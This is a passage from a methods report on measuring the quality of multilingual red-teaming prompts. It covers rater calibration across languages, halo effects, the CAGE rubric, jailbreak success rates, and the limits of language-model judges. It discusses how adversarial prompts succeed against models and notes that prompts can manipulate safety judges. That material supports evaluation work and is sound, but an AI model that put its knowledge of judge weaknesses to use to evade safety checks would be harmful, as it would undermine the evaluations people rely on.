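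One bilingual rater is enough to remove the software's warning, but the comparison between languages then depends on that person's tastes. If bilingual raters' personal preferences for one language over the other have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the estimated gap has a standard error of at least 0.3 points with one rater and about 0.15 with four.

Anchor prompts are texts that every panel scores. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, used shared texts in this way to evaluate translations into and out of English. Professional translators scored translations in their own language pair and a shared set of 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Earlier evaluators had agreed on the scores for this set, which covered the full range of quality. If a translator's average for the set was 3.2 and the agreed average was 3.0,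 the translator was 0.2 too lenient, and the simplest correction was to subtract 0.2 from their other scores. To compare languages, the researchers applied the same kind of shift to each language pair. They report that the correction brought the scores closer to automatic measures and to their own expectations of quality.

In the invented case, suppose all the panels also score the same 50 English anchor prompts. Subtracting each panel's anchor average from its main average removes the severity term of 0.0333 but adds 0.50/150, or 0.0033, because the anchor scores also contain noise. Reliability rises from 0.54 to 0.90 with the same three raters, compared with 0.79 for ten raters without anchors. If a group's shared standard also applies to the anchors, the subtraction removes its effect too.

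All this assumes that people are equally severe in English and in their own language. Licht and colleagues call the equivalent objection to their method fair, but suppose that translators use the same standards for both tasks. If raters' extra severity towards their own language had a variance of 0.05, the reliability in the invented case would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. If all German specialists were stricter about German than about English, they would share the same error, and hiring more of them wouldn't reduce it. This difference in severity is most likely for fluency, because a German who forgives awkward English may still object to awkward German. English anchors therefore suit realism and technique fidelity better than fluency.

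### A linked design

Educational testers have already built something similar for the same five languages as the TELUS Digital review. In *Cross-language benchmarking seminar to calibrate examples of spoken production*, Breton, Lepage and North describe a 2008 meeting of 48 experts who assessed teenagers speaking a foreign language. Earlier meetings had set standards for each language separately, and the organisers suspected that some had been stricter than others, so they recruited people who could assess at least two languages well and a third adequately. Before the meeting, each expert ranked 10 to 12 recordings in two languages, and a Rasch analysis combined the rankings. At the meeting, one group assessed English, French and German, another assessed English, French and Spanish, and both assessed some of the same English or French recordings. Links were harder to find for some languages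 than for others, since 46 of the experts could assess English but only 18 could assess Italian.

A prompt review needs raters with red-teaming experience as well, so its links would have to be thinner. One workable design has five panels of six native-speaking specialists:

- Each panel scores the same random sample of 100 prompts in its own language.
- All 30 specialists score 40 English anchor prompts for realism and technique fidelity. The anchors range from poor to excellent, because a prompt that gets a 5 from everyone reveals nothing about severity.
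- The languages form a ring: English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and back to English. In each panel, two people also score 40 of the next language's prompts and two others score 40 of the previous one's. Every neighbouring pair then has four bilingual raters, two from each side.
- For fluency, each panel also scores 20 prompts by professional native writers, mixed in with the rest.

This comes to 5,600 readings, a little over twice what TELUS Digital needed to review 2,500 prompts once. The professionally written prompts are similar to the professional human translations whose scores Licht and colleagues considered as a second fixed point. If the Italian panel gives its professional prompts 4.7 and the German panel gives its own 4.3, the German panel is probably stricter about fluency. This assumes the professional writers are equally good in both languages, which is easier to defend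 than assuming the same of a generator.

The team should start the analysis while people are still rating, so that if a bilingual specialist drops out and leaves two panels without a link, it can still move someone from one panel to the other. Linacre argues that judges' scores at the Salt Lake City Winter Olympics also needed to be analyzed during the judging, and that this would have prevented a scandal. For PISA 2022, an international test of school students, the OECD reported how reliably people coded written answers within and across countries.

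For realism and technique fidelity, the design gives two estimates of each language gap, one from the anchors and one from the bilinguals. If Italian is 0.4 ahead of German on the anchor estimate and 0.1 ahead on the bilingual estimate, the team should report both figures, since neither method is clearly more trustworthy. The ring allows another check on the bilinguals, because the gaps between neighbours should add up to zero around the ring, apart from chance. A large total would mean that at least one link is faulty. A total near zero is less informative because errors can cancel out, as they would if the bilinguals on both sides of German were too lenient towards it by the same amount.

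## Whether the three criteria measure different things

After raters score each prompt for realism, technique fidelity and fluency, the team has to decide whether to report the three scores separately or combine them. A combined score gives one ranking and one cutoff, and averaging reduces noise. For example, *A Generalizability Analysis of the Mobile Phone Addiction Tendency Scale*, a study of a questionnaire for Chinese students, found a generalizability coefficient of 0.91 for the total score and between 0.6 and 0.8 for its four parts.

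The parts of that questionnaire are symptoms of one problem, but a prompt can have unrelated faults that need different repairs. Of the two hypothetical Italian prompts in the first section, the fluent one with hardly any role-play needs a new scenario, and the stilted one needs a native editor. If the first gets 5 for fluency and 2 for technique fidelity, and the second gets the reverse, both average 3.5, which doesn't show which repair each prompt needs. Separate scores help only if raters judge each criterion without being influenced by the others.

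### Halo

Raters may instead let one overall impression influence every score, which is called halo. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three causes: a general impression of the work, one dominant feature, and a failure to tell the criteria apart. For example, a reviewer who dislikes stilted German might mark a prompt down for realism and technique fidelity as well as for fluency.

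Scores on two criteria can also rise together because the qualities they measure are correlated. For example, a generator that handles a request well may produce both a plausible scenario and a complete attack. Researchers call this true halo, and they call the distortion introduced by raters illusory halo. A correlation between raw scores can reflect both.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, looked for illusory halo in ratings of short texts. Crowd workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Some tasks asked about one criterion and others about all five at once. The average marks hardly changed, but a worker's marks for the same text were closer together when the worker rated all five criteria at once. Their variance across criteria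 fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles.

Halo probably explains part of that fall. But the single-criterion tasks ran on different days, and a worker's standards can shift from day to day, which would spread the marks out even without halo in the combined task.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, also cites a finding that rating each criterion in a separate task makes the ratings less correlated, but costs more. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites a Rasch study reporting that the order of the criteria can also influence halo. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), human raters gave each essay an overall mark before marking three separate qualities. That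 order may encourage raters to match the separate marks to the overall one.

### Separating true correlation from rater error

Multivariate generalizability theory can separate true correlation between criteria from a rater's personal halo effect if at least two raters score the same prompts on every criterion. For each source of variation, the analyst estimates a variance for each criterion and a covariance for each pair of criteria. A covariance measures how much two scores vary together, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation.

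The method compares the covariance between two criteria when the marks come from the same rater and when they come from different raters. Suppose one rater's realism and technique marks have a covariance of 0.18 across prompts, but pairing that rater's realism marks with another rater's technique marks gives 0.10. Two people who work independently don't share a personal impression of a prompt, so 0.10 estimates the true covariance between realism and technique. The remaining 0.08 is error common to one rater's marks on both criteria.

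Software that estimates only variances can still produce these figures. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, studied students' test scores before and after an educational programme. They analysed each set of scores and the sum of the two, then used the formula

covariance = (variance of the sum − the two separate variances) / 2.

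If the true variances are 0.30 for realism, 0.40 for technique fidelity and 0.90 for their sum, the true covariance is (0.90 − 0.30 − 0.40)/2, or 0.10.

The simpler analysis treats the criterion as one more facet. Its prompt-by-rater component is the mean error covariance over all pairs of criteria, so it can't show that halo links realism to technique fidelity more strongly than to fluency.

Neither analysis detects halo that all the raters share. If every German reviewer treats stilted wording as a sign of a weak attack, different reviewers' marks will also correlate, and the analyst will mistake the shared bias for true covariance.

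### An invented composite

The figures below are for one rater's scores and extend the same example to all three criteria.

| | True scores | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, variance | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Technique fidelity, variance | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Fluency, variance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Realism and technique fidelity, covariance | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Realism and fluency, covariance | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Technique fidelity and fluency, covariance | 0.02 | 0.03 |

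The variance of an average of three scores is the sum of their variances plus twice the sum of their covariances, all divided by nine. The true variance of the average is therefore

[0.30 + 0.40 + 0.05 + 2(0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02)] / 9 = 1.05/9 = 0.117.

If the errors are independent, their covariances are zero and the error variance is

(0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 9 = 0.40/9 = 0.044.

The reliability is 1.05/(1.05 + 0.40), or 0.72. With the error covariances in the table, the error variance becomes

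[0.40 + 2(0.08 + 0.04 + 0.03)] / 9 = 0.70/9 = 0.078,

and the reliability falls to 1.05/(1.05 + 0.70), or 0.60. An analyst who ignored halo would therefore overstate the reliability by 0.12.

Realism has a reliability of 0.60, technique fidelity 0.73 and fluency 0.50. Even with independent errors, the average of the three is no more reliable than technique fidelity alone. Averaging reduces the standard error from 0.39 for technique fidelity to 0.21, but it also reduces the true standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.34, because a prompt's strengths on one criterion offset its weaknesses on another.

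Equal weights don't give the criteria equal influence, either. Fluency's variance of 0.05 and its covariances of 0.03 and 0.02 add up to 0.10, less than 10% of the total of 1.05. A team that cares more about fluency would have to give it a larger weight. *Composite Reliability of Workplace Based Assessment of International Medical Graduates* describes setting weights this way when combining several assessments of doctors, partly to show assessors how much each one matters.

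Giving each criterion to a different rater would make the errors independent and raise the reliability from 0.60 to 0.72, but three people would have to read each prompt. If those three people each scored all the criteria, the error variance, including the part due to halo, would fall to a third of its single-rater value, and the reliability would be 0.82. So if reading the prompts takes most of the raters' time, it is better to have every rater score every criterion.

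Halo can make differences between criteria more reliable. The true variance of realism minus technique fidelity is 0.30 + 0.40 − 2(0.10), or 0.50. The error variance is 0.35 if errors are independent, but 0.35 − 2(0.08), or 0.19, with the shared error from halo. The reliability of the difference rises from 0.59 to 0.72 because a rater's general liking for a prompt cancels out in the subtraction. This gain depends on halo raising or lowering both marks by about the same amount. If a rater instead gives both criteria the same mark, the difference is always zero and can't show how the criteria differ.

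### What a Rasch analysis assumes

The basic many-facet Rasch model gives each prompt a single quality value across all criteria. One criterion can be harder than another, but only by the same amount for every prompt. Suppose an average rater gives one prompt 5 for fluency and 1 for technique fidelity, and gives another prompt the reverse. If the two criteria are equally difficult and the thresholds are those of the earlier worked case, both prompts get a quality of 0 logits, and the expected mark is 3 for each prompt on each criterion.

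The four actual marks have standardized residuals of about 2.1 or −2.1, so the analyst could notice that something is wrong. But anyone who saw only the two quality estimates would think the prompts were alike. To avoid this, the analyst can fit a separate model to each criterion or use a multidimensional model, which estimates several qualities for each prompt and the correlations between them. The six safety questions that Niu and colleagues analysed did not form a single scale, so they needed a similar approach.

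Fit statistics are hard to use for detecting halo. Eckes and Jin explain that when the criteria are equally difficult, a rater who gives nearly the same mark on every criterion looks too consistent, which pushes the statistics below 1. When the difficulties vary widely, such uniform marks differ from the model's predictions and push the statistics above 1.

Eckes and Jin therefore used a model that estimates how likely each rater is to treat all criteria as equally difficult. They applied it to essays from TestDaF, a German language exam. None of the 18 trained raters who used three criteria clearly showed halo, but three of the 12 who used nine criteria did. Allowing for halo did not improve the model's fit in either case. *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment* likewise reports signs of halo in only one of five specially trained raters.

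These results suggest that training helps, but the test can miss halo. The TestDaF raters marked an average of about 30 essays each in one set and 36 in the other, and many of the criteria were similar in difficulty. If two criteria are equally hard, the model may not flag a rater who always gives them the same mark, even when the essays deserve different marks on the two.

### The CAGE rubric

A closer parallel to a prompt review comes from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, which introduces the generator that Choi and colleagues used for their four-language comparison. Its rubric for prompts has three criteria:

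- **Risk alignment (0 to 5):** how many of the elements expected for the risk category, such as an action and a target, the prompt contains.
- **Plausibility (0 to 5):** the number of yes answers to five questions about whether the setting fits, the person behaves sensibly, the method would work, the tools are obtainable and the topic is a current issue in the country.
- **Cultural specificity (0 to 3):** how deeply the prompt depends on local details.

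The three scores add up to a total from 0 to 13. Risk alignment measures how complete the harmful request is, not technique fidelity, and the rubric does not measure fluency. Plausibility and cultural specificity overlap by design, because a reference to a Korean news story can earn points for both, so their scores would correlate even if raters showed no halo effect.

The formula for risk alignment appears to contain a mistake. According to the text, essential elements count for more than optional ones, but the printed equation gives the 0.8 weight to optional elements. A prompt with every essential element and no optional ones would score 4 out of 5 under the description and 1 under the equation. It is unclear which version the raters used.

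Similar total scores can hide different weaknesses. In GPT-4.1's ratings of the Korean prompts, those about security threats averaged 8.22 in total, and those seeking financial, legal or medical advice averaged 8.34. But the security prompts scored lower for plausibility (2.17 compared with 3.63) and need more believable scenarios, while the advice prompts scored lower for cultural specificity (0.84 compared with 1.52) and need more local detail. Across all 12 risk categories, average risk alignment and average plausibility had a correlation of only about 0.05, which suggests that the two scores carry different information, at least about categories.

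To check GPT-4.1, Kim and colleagues sampled 200 original prompts and made a direct translation and a CAGE version of each. Native Korean speakers scored both sets with the same rubric. The averages for the CAGE versions were:

| | People | GPT-4.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk alignment | 3.28 | 3.95 | −0.67 |
| Plausibility | 4.06 | 3.35 | +0.71 |
| Cultural specificity | 2.34 | 2.49 | −0.15 |
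| Total | 9.68 | 9.79 | −0.11 |

Kim and colleagues cite the small gap between the human and GPT-4.1 totals as evidence that the rubric is reliable. But the totals are close only because two much larger gaps cancel out. People rated the prompts higher than GPT-4.1 did on plausibility and lower on completeness.

The study doesn't report the number of human raters or how well they agreed with one another. Matching averages don't show agreement on individual prompts. The sample may also be unusual, because GPT-4.1's average of 2.49 for cultural specificity is higher than its average for any single category in the main evaluation. The evidence that CAGE prompts score higher than direct translations is much stronger, with a gap of more than six points in both the human and GPT-4.1 ratings.

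### Checklists and holistic scales

A yes-or-no checklist leaves less room for a general impression and shows the writer what to repair, such as a method that wouldn't work. On a holistic scale, an expert gives one mark for realism and can take account of things the checklist's author didn't think of, but a mark of 2 doesn't show what is wrong with the prompt.

The CAGE rubric scores plausibility by adding up answers, which can produce odd results. A prompt with an impossible method can still score 4 out of 5, while a believable fraud attempt loses a point if fraud isn't in the news. The rubric would be better if it required a workable method and dropped the question about current issues, since many real attacks don't involve them.

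Most comparisons of the two formats use language models to judge model responses. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer two to four yes-or-no questions written for each risk category, and its verdicts matched those of three Korean annotators 71.8% of the time on average. With a general rubric from the HarmBench test set, the average was 55.4%. The questions were also more specific than the rubric, so the format may not explain the higher agreement. Kim and colleagues say they sampled 300 responses, but the published percentages fit a sample of 65 or a multiple of 65, not 300.

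*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The most accurate, JADES, splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores each answer on a five-level scale. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, came second. A judge that gave a single holistic verdict did worse, but so did JailbreakRadar, which requires a response to meet three separate criteria. The results therefore support breaking a judgment into well-chosen parts, but not choosing yes-or-no questions over scales.

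### What the scores predict

Valid quality scores should predict something outside the rating session, most obviously attack success rate. CAGE prompts had higher quality scores than direct translations and succeeded more often in all 12 combinations of four target models and three attack methods. For example, when the testers sent the prompts unmodified to Llama 3.1, the success rate was 43.8% for CAGE prompts and 28.2% for translations.

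This comparison is between two sets of prompts, so it doesn't show that a higher-rated prompt within either set is more likely to succeed. Results by risk category suggest that the link between rated quality and success is weak. The two categories of CAGE prompts that seek private or confidential information had the lowest quality totals of the 12. Sent unmodified, these prompts had the highest success rate of any risk domain against Llama 3.1 (53.6%) and the lowest against Gemma 2 (5.0%).

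A second experiment compared generic and more specific prompts in English and Korean. Specificity lowered the success rate in five of nine combinations of model and attack in English, but raised it in all nine in Korean. For unmodified prompts sent to Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 16.7% to 8.6% in English and rose from 32.4% to 43.8% in Korean. Kim and colleagues suggest that details make a threat easier for the model to detect in a familiar culture but not in an unfamiliar one. If so, a detailed English prompt that correctly receives a high mark may be less likely to succeed than a generic one.

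*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

Their example of incoherence is a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The first had 392 responses to choose from for each prompt and the second had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

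Measurement can fail because the judge makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of successes detected × α) + (share of failures counted as successes × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge detects 76% of the first system's successes and 90% of the second's, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of their failures as successes. The same could happen with two sets of prompts if one draws longer or more confusing responses. The definition of success matters even more. On the same Llama 3.1 responses to unmodified misinformation prompts, the success rate was 48.8% with the rubric written for CAGE and 2.6% with HarmBench's.

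The prompts can also make the measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that an earlier study had treated as harmful. An answer to one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, but seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model should answer a harmless request, so including one can raise the success rate.

Attack success is a poor check on realism, even when it is measured soundly. Real attackers often fail, and a well-defended model may refuse every realistic prompt, while nonsense strings that no ordinary user would type can succeed. To test realism, a team would need to compare prompts with what attackers actually send. Success is a better test of technique fidelity, because a fully executed technique should usually work better than a broken version of the same prompt, at least against models vulnerable to that technique.

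### A study to settle the question

To test whether the three criteria measure different things, a team could change one quality of a prompt at a time. It would start with 40 prompts in one language and make three altered copies of each: one with an implausible scenario, one with an incomplete technique and one with stilted wording. A separate group of experts would check that each change affected, as far as possible, only the intended quality. The study would also include 80 ordinary prompts from the generator and 40 real attacks from an AI provider's logs, with personal details removed.

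Sixteen specialists would each read one version of every altered prompt and all 120 other prompts, without knowing which were real. Eight would score all three criteria at once, and the other eight would score one criterion per session, with the sessions a week apart. That makes 5,120 readings.

If stilted wording lowers technique scores only when raters score all three criteria at once, the combined form is causing a halo effect. If it lowers them in both groups, the raters share a prejudice or the definition of the technique is unclear. Lower realism scores for stilted prompts would be harder to interpret, but the real attacks would show how often attackers write that way and whether the realism scores distinguish real attacks from generated ones.

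The team would then send every version to the same models the same number of times, and have people check the judge's errors separately for each kind of alteration. If an incomplete technique lowers the success rate but stilted wording doesn't, the two scores predict different things.

The 80 ordinary prompts would be used to estimate the true correlations between criteria. A correlation of 0.3 would have a margin of about 0.2 on either side, or somewhat more after allowing for rater error, which is still enough to distinguish it from 0.9. If all three correlations were above 0.9 and each alteration moved all the scores together even in separate sessions, one score would be enough. If the correlations were closer to 0.3 and each alteration mainly moved its own score, the team should report all three scores and set a separate minimum for each.

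## Whether language models can replace expert raters

Each study proposed in the last three sections would need 640 to 5,600 expert readings. Language models are far cheaper than experts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, obtained more than 110,000 model responses, nearly all of them scores for student essays, for about $460. At that price, 5,600 readings would cost about $23, though the largest models cost more.

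A model judge can score every prompt in every language. It can also score each criterion in a separate request, whereas a person would have to reread the prompt each time. Using a model also spares people from spending weeks reading requests for help with violence or abuse.

The case against replacing expert raters with language models is that model judges from different companies make the same mistakes, their ratings depend on how their instructions are worded, and they may be poor at judging fluency and local realism. Most of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed still trusted human judgment more. They also found it restrictive to rely on outside companies' models, because the work involves harmful content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,442 human-verified labels of model responses and finds that the judges greatly overestimate how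 often attacks succeed. Judging prompts adds another risk, because a prompt written to manipulate one language model may also manipulate the judge.

### Why repeated runs are not independent raters

Running a judge several times is like having one expert reread the same prompts, so close agreement between runs doesn't show that another judge would agree. Kishore's tutorial separates the judge's scoring tendencies from random variation between runs. In its simulated data, three models mark 120 requests from learners on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model marks every request five times with each of four judge instructions, for a total of 7,200 marks. The instructions contain the same rubric but differ in details such as the order of the descriptions.

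| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learners' requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Judge instruction | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Request × instruction | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Request × model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Instruction × model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Request × instruction × model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run and remaining error | 0.108 | 6.7% |

If a team uses one model and one instruction, the three interactions that involve the request are the same in every run. They add up to 0.278, and a comparison between runs counts them as real differences between requests. The agreement between runs is therefore

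(1.089 + 0.278) / (1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108) = 0.93.

If other models and instructions would have been equally acceptable, the 0.278 counts as error, and the generalizability coefficient is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Even an unlimited number of runs would remove only the 0.108, which would raise the coefficient to 0.80.

| Instructions | Models | Runs | Calls per request | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
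| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Kishore therefore advises spreading the calls over several models and instructions instead of repeating the same call. Four instructions are too few to estimate their variance well, so the tutorial recommends six to ten, with two experts checking that they all mean the same thing. Good models are scarcer, and with only three, the 95% interval for the model variance component runs from 0.020 to 4.136. A team that will always use the same three models can treat them as fixed, which raises the coefficient for the 12-call design from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure doesn't indicate how another capable model would have scored the prompts.

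Kishore chose the variances to illustrate the method, so a team should estimate its own.

### Judges on a safety benchmark

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar analysis of real data from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons funded the work. Four language models answered 36 of the benchmark's prompts, and three judges then decided whether each response was safe. Three responses were missing, which left 141 items, each a prompt paired with a response. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

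Differences in severity between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and item-by-judge interaction for another 16.7%. Differences between items in the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%. The wording of the judge instruction accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the judge accounted for 12.4%. Changing the wording therefore had little effect on the average verdict but made some judges stricter relative to others.

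These are shares of the variance in the benchmark's average score, not in single ratings. Averaging over 141 items divides the item-by-judge component by 141 but leaves the judge component, which reflects differences in severity, unchanged. In single ratings, the item-by-judge component must therefore be about 54 times as large as the judge component (16.7 × 141 / 43.8). Severity is the main concern when comparing the average quality of two prompt sets, but judges' disagreements over particular items matter when choosing which prompts to discard.

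Messing's projections also support adding judges rather than runs. Compared with one judge and one instruction, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five instructions and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The data are all in English, and the analysis doesn't show which judge is right.

### Agreement without accuracy

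Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

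k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. The denominator is the factor that explained the misleading standard errors in POPQUORN. Here ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models on a task closer to prompt review. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were asked to choose the better response in each of 300 pairs from a safety dataset. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so the three were equivalent to only 1.37 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge. A larger panel that also included smaller open-weight models was equivalent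 to 3.11 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

On 400 pairs from a general dataset, the same three models were about 92% accurate, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Mistakes in the human labels could explain some of this correlation, because every judge that answers a mislabeled pair correctly is counted as wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 5% of pairs, the correlation would still be about 0.33. Experts could check for label mistakes by rereading the pairs on which all the judges contradict the label.

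Model judges can be wrong when they are unanimous, and a Rasch analysis by Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, suggests that disagreement between them doesn't identify the prompts that need an expert either. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight language models with up to 14 billion parameters did the same. Cong and colleagues fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings, which gave each summary two quality estimates. The rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.37, rising to 0.69 for the experts and the seven largest language models.

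They then measured how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion, using the average distance between the actual marks and those the Rasch model predicted. The rank correlation of this difficulty between people and language models was only 0.09, and it was no higher for the experts and larger models. Consistency was more often hard for the language models to judge, and coherence for people. An average over three experts is noisy, which would lower the correlation even if both groups struggled with the same summaries. The language models were also small by current standards. Still, a team that sends experts only the prompts on which model judges disagree could miss many that the model judges all get wrong.

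### Severity, halo and new versions

Sunkavalli treated language-model judges as a testing organisation would treat new examiners, and fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian school exam, three times each. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below. But every judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56, so a team choosing a judge by correlation would hardly notice the difference in severity.

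Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained people. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of it. The spread is usually wider among eleven raters than between two, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the judges.

The variance components for the Portuguese essays imply that the average of all twelve judges would have a generalizability coefficient of about 0.97 for ranking essays on the same topic. But a rough calculation from the individual judges' correlations suggests that this average would correlate with the human scores at only about 0.6. Some of that gap is due to noise in the human scores, which came from essay-correction websites that did not identify the raters.

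When Sunkavalli compared judges and human raters on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The study's planned comparison had suggested that judges showed more halo than trained people, but it used different essays and rubrics for the two groups. Requesting each criterion's score separately also roughly halved the halo in a test of six cheaper models. For a prompt review, that would mean three short requests per prompt instead of one.

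Model updates are harder to control. Severity changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, by 19 to 133 points. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score on the same essays by 133 points. A team that changed models between two batches of prompts could mistake such a drop for a decline in the generator. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

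### Fluency and local knowledge

*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o as a judge with native speakers of Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi. Both rated several qualities of 2,000 texts from 0 to 2. The texts were synthetic training data, such as stories, dialogues and reasoning problems, and contained no attacks. GPT-4o and the native speakers agreed well on toxicity, but less on fluency and on whether dialogue sounded natural in the language. Agreement showed no clear pattern by language.

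The high agreement on toxicity means little, because the texts came from harmless topics and hardly any were toxic. Chitale and colleagues report only percent agreement, which doesn't correct for this skew. On fluency, native speakers gave nearly everything the top mark, so most disagreements must be cases in which GPT-4o was stricter. Korean speakers in the CAGE check also rated the prompts' plausibility higher than GPT-4.1 did. In a prompt review, passing stilted text would be a worse error than being too strict, but UPDESH contained too little poor writing to test whether GPT-4o does this. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

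The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies in which LLM judges agreed poorly with people in Marathi, Bengali, Punjabi and Odia. It also cites work by Fu and Liu in which models judged the same content in several languages, and agreement across languages was low (average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3). Translation may have changed some of the content, but if it didn't, comparing languages by a judge's scores is as doubtful as it was with GPT-4.1's scores for Khmer and Japanese.

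### Correcting the judges with an expert sample

A compromise is to have judges score every prompt and experts score a random sample, then use the sample to correct the judges' average. The simplest version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, is

corrected average = judges' average for all prompts − average of (judge score − expert score) in the sample.

In an invented example, a language model judge gives 8,000 Italian prompts an average fluency score of 4.4. Experts rate a random 200 of them and average 4.1, while the judge averages 4.5 on the same 200. The judge is 0.4 too lenient on that sample, so subtracting 0.4 from its overall average gives a corrected average of 4.0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this kind of estimate is unbiased for yes/no verdicts, however inaccurate the judge is.

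The correction saves work only if the judge's scores follow the experts' scores fairly closely. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 for the experts' scores, 0.7 for the judge's and 0.6 for the differences between them. The standard error is then √(0.6²/200 + 0.7²/8,000), or 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the experts' 200 scores alone. Without the judge, experts would need to score about 340 prompts to be as precise. If the differences varied more than the experts' scores, this simple correction would be less precise than using the experts' scores alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a refinement that avoids most of this problem by giving a poor judge less weight.

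Those standard errors leave out differences in how severely experts rate. With the rater variance of 0.10 from the earlier Italian example, the choice of three experts adds a standard error of √(0.10/3), or 0.18, much larger than 0.043. Model judges can therefore reduce the number of expert readings needed, but not the number of experts. Having ten experts read 20 prompts each would be better than having three read about 67 each.

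Very small samples are also risky. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items, and cites a finding that with very few labels the correction can be worse than using the human labels alone. The sample should be random, and *Metric Match* (2026) notes that it typically is. If experts read only the prompts that the judge rejected, they learn nothing about the faults it missed. TELUS Digital's sample would have suited this method well.

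The correction can fail badly when a judge's errors differ by language and the team uses one correction for all of them. For pass/fail verdicts, a common formula is

corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of good prompts that the judge passes and specificity is the share of faulty ones that it fails. Suppose 80% of prompts carry out their attack technique in both Italian and German. The judge fails 80% of the faulty prompts in each language, but it passes 95% of the good Italian prompts and only 85% of the good German ones. Its pass rates are 80% and 72%. If the team measures sensitivity and specificity in Italian and applies them to both languages, the corrected rates are 80% and 69%. The correction has widened a gap that doesn't exist.

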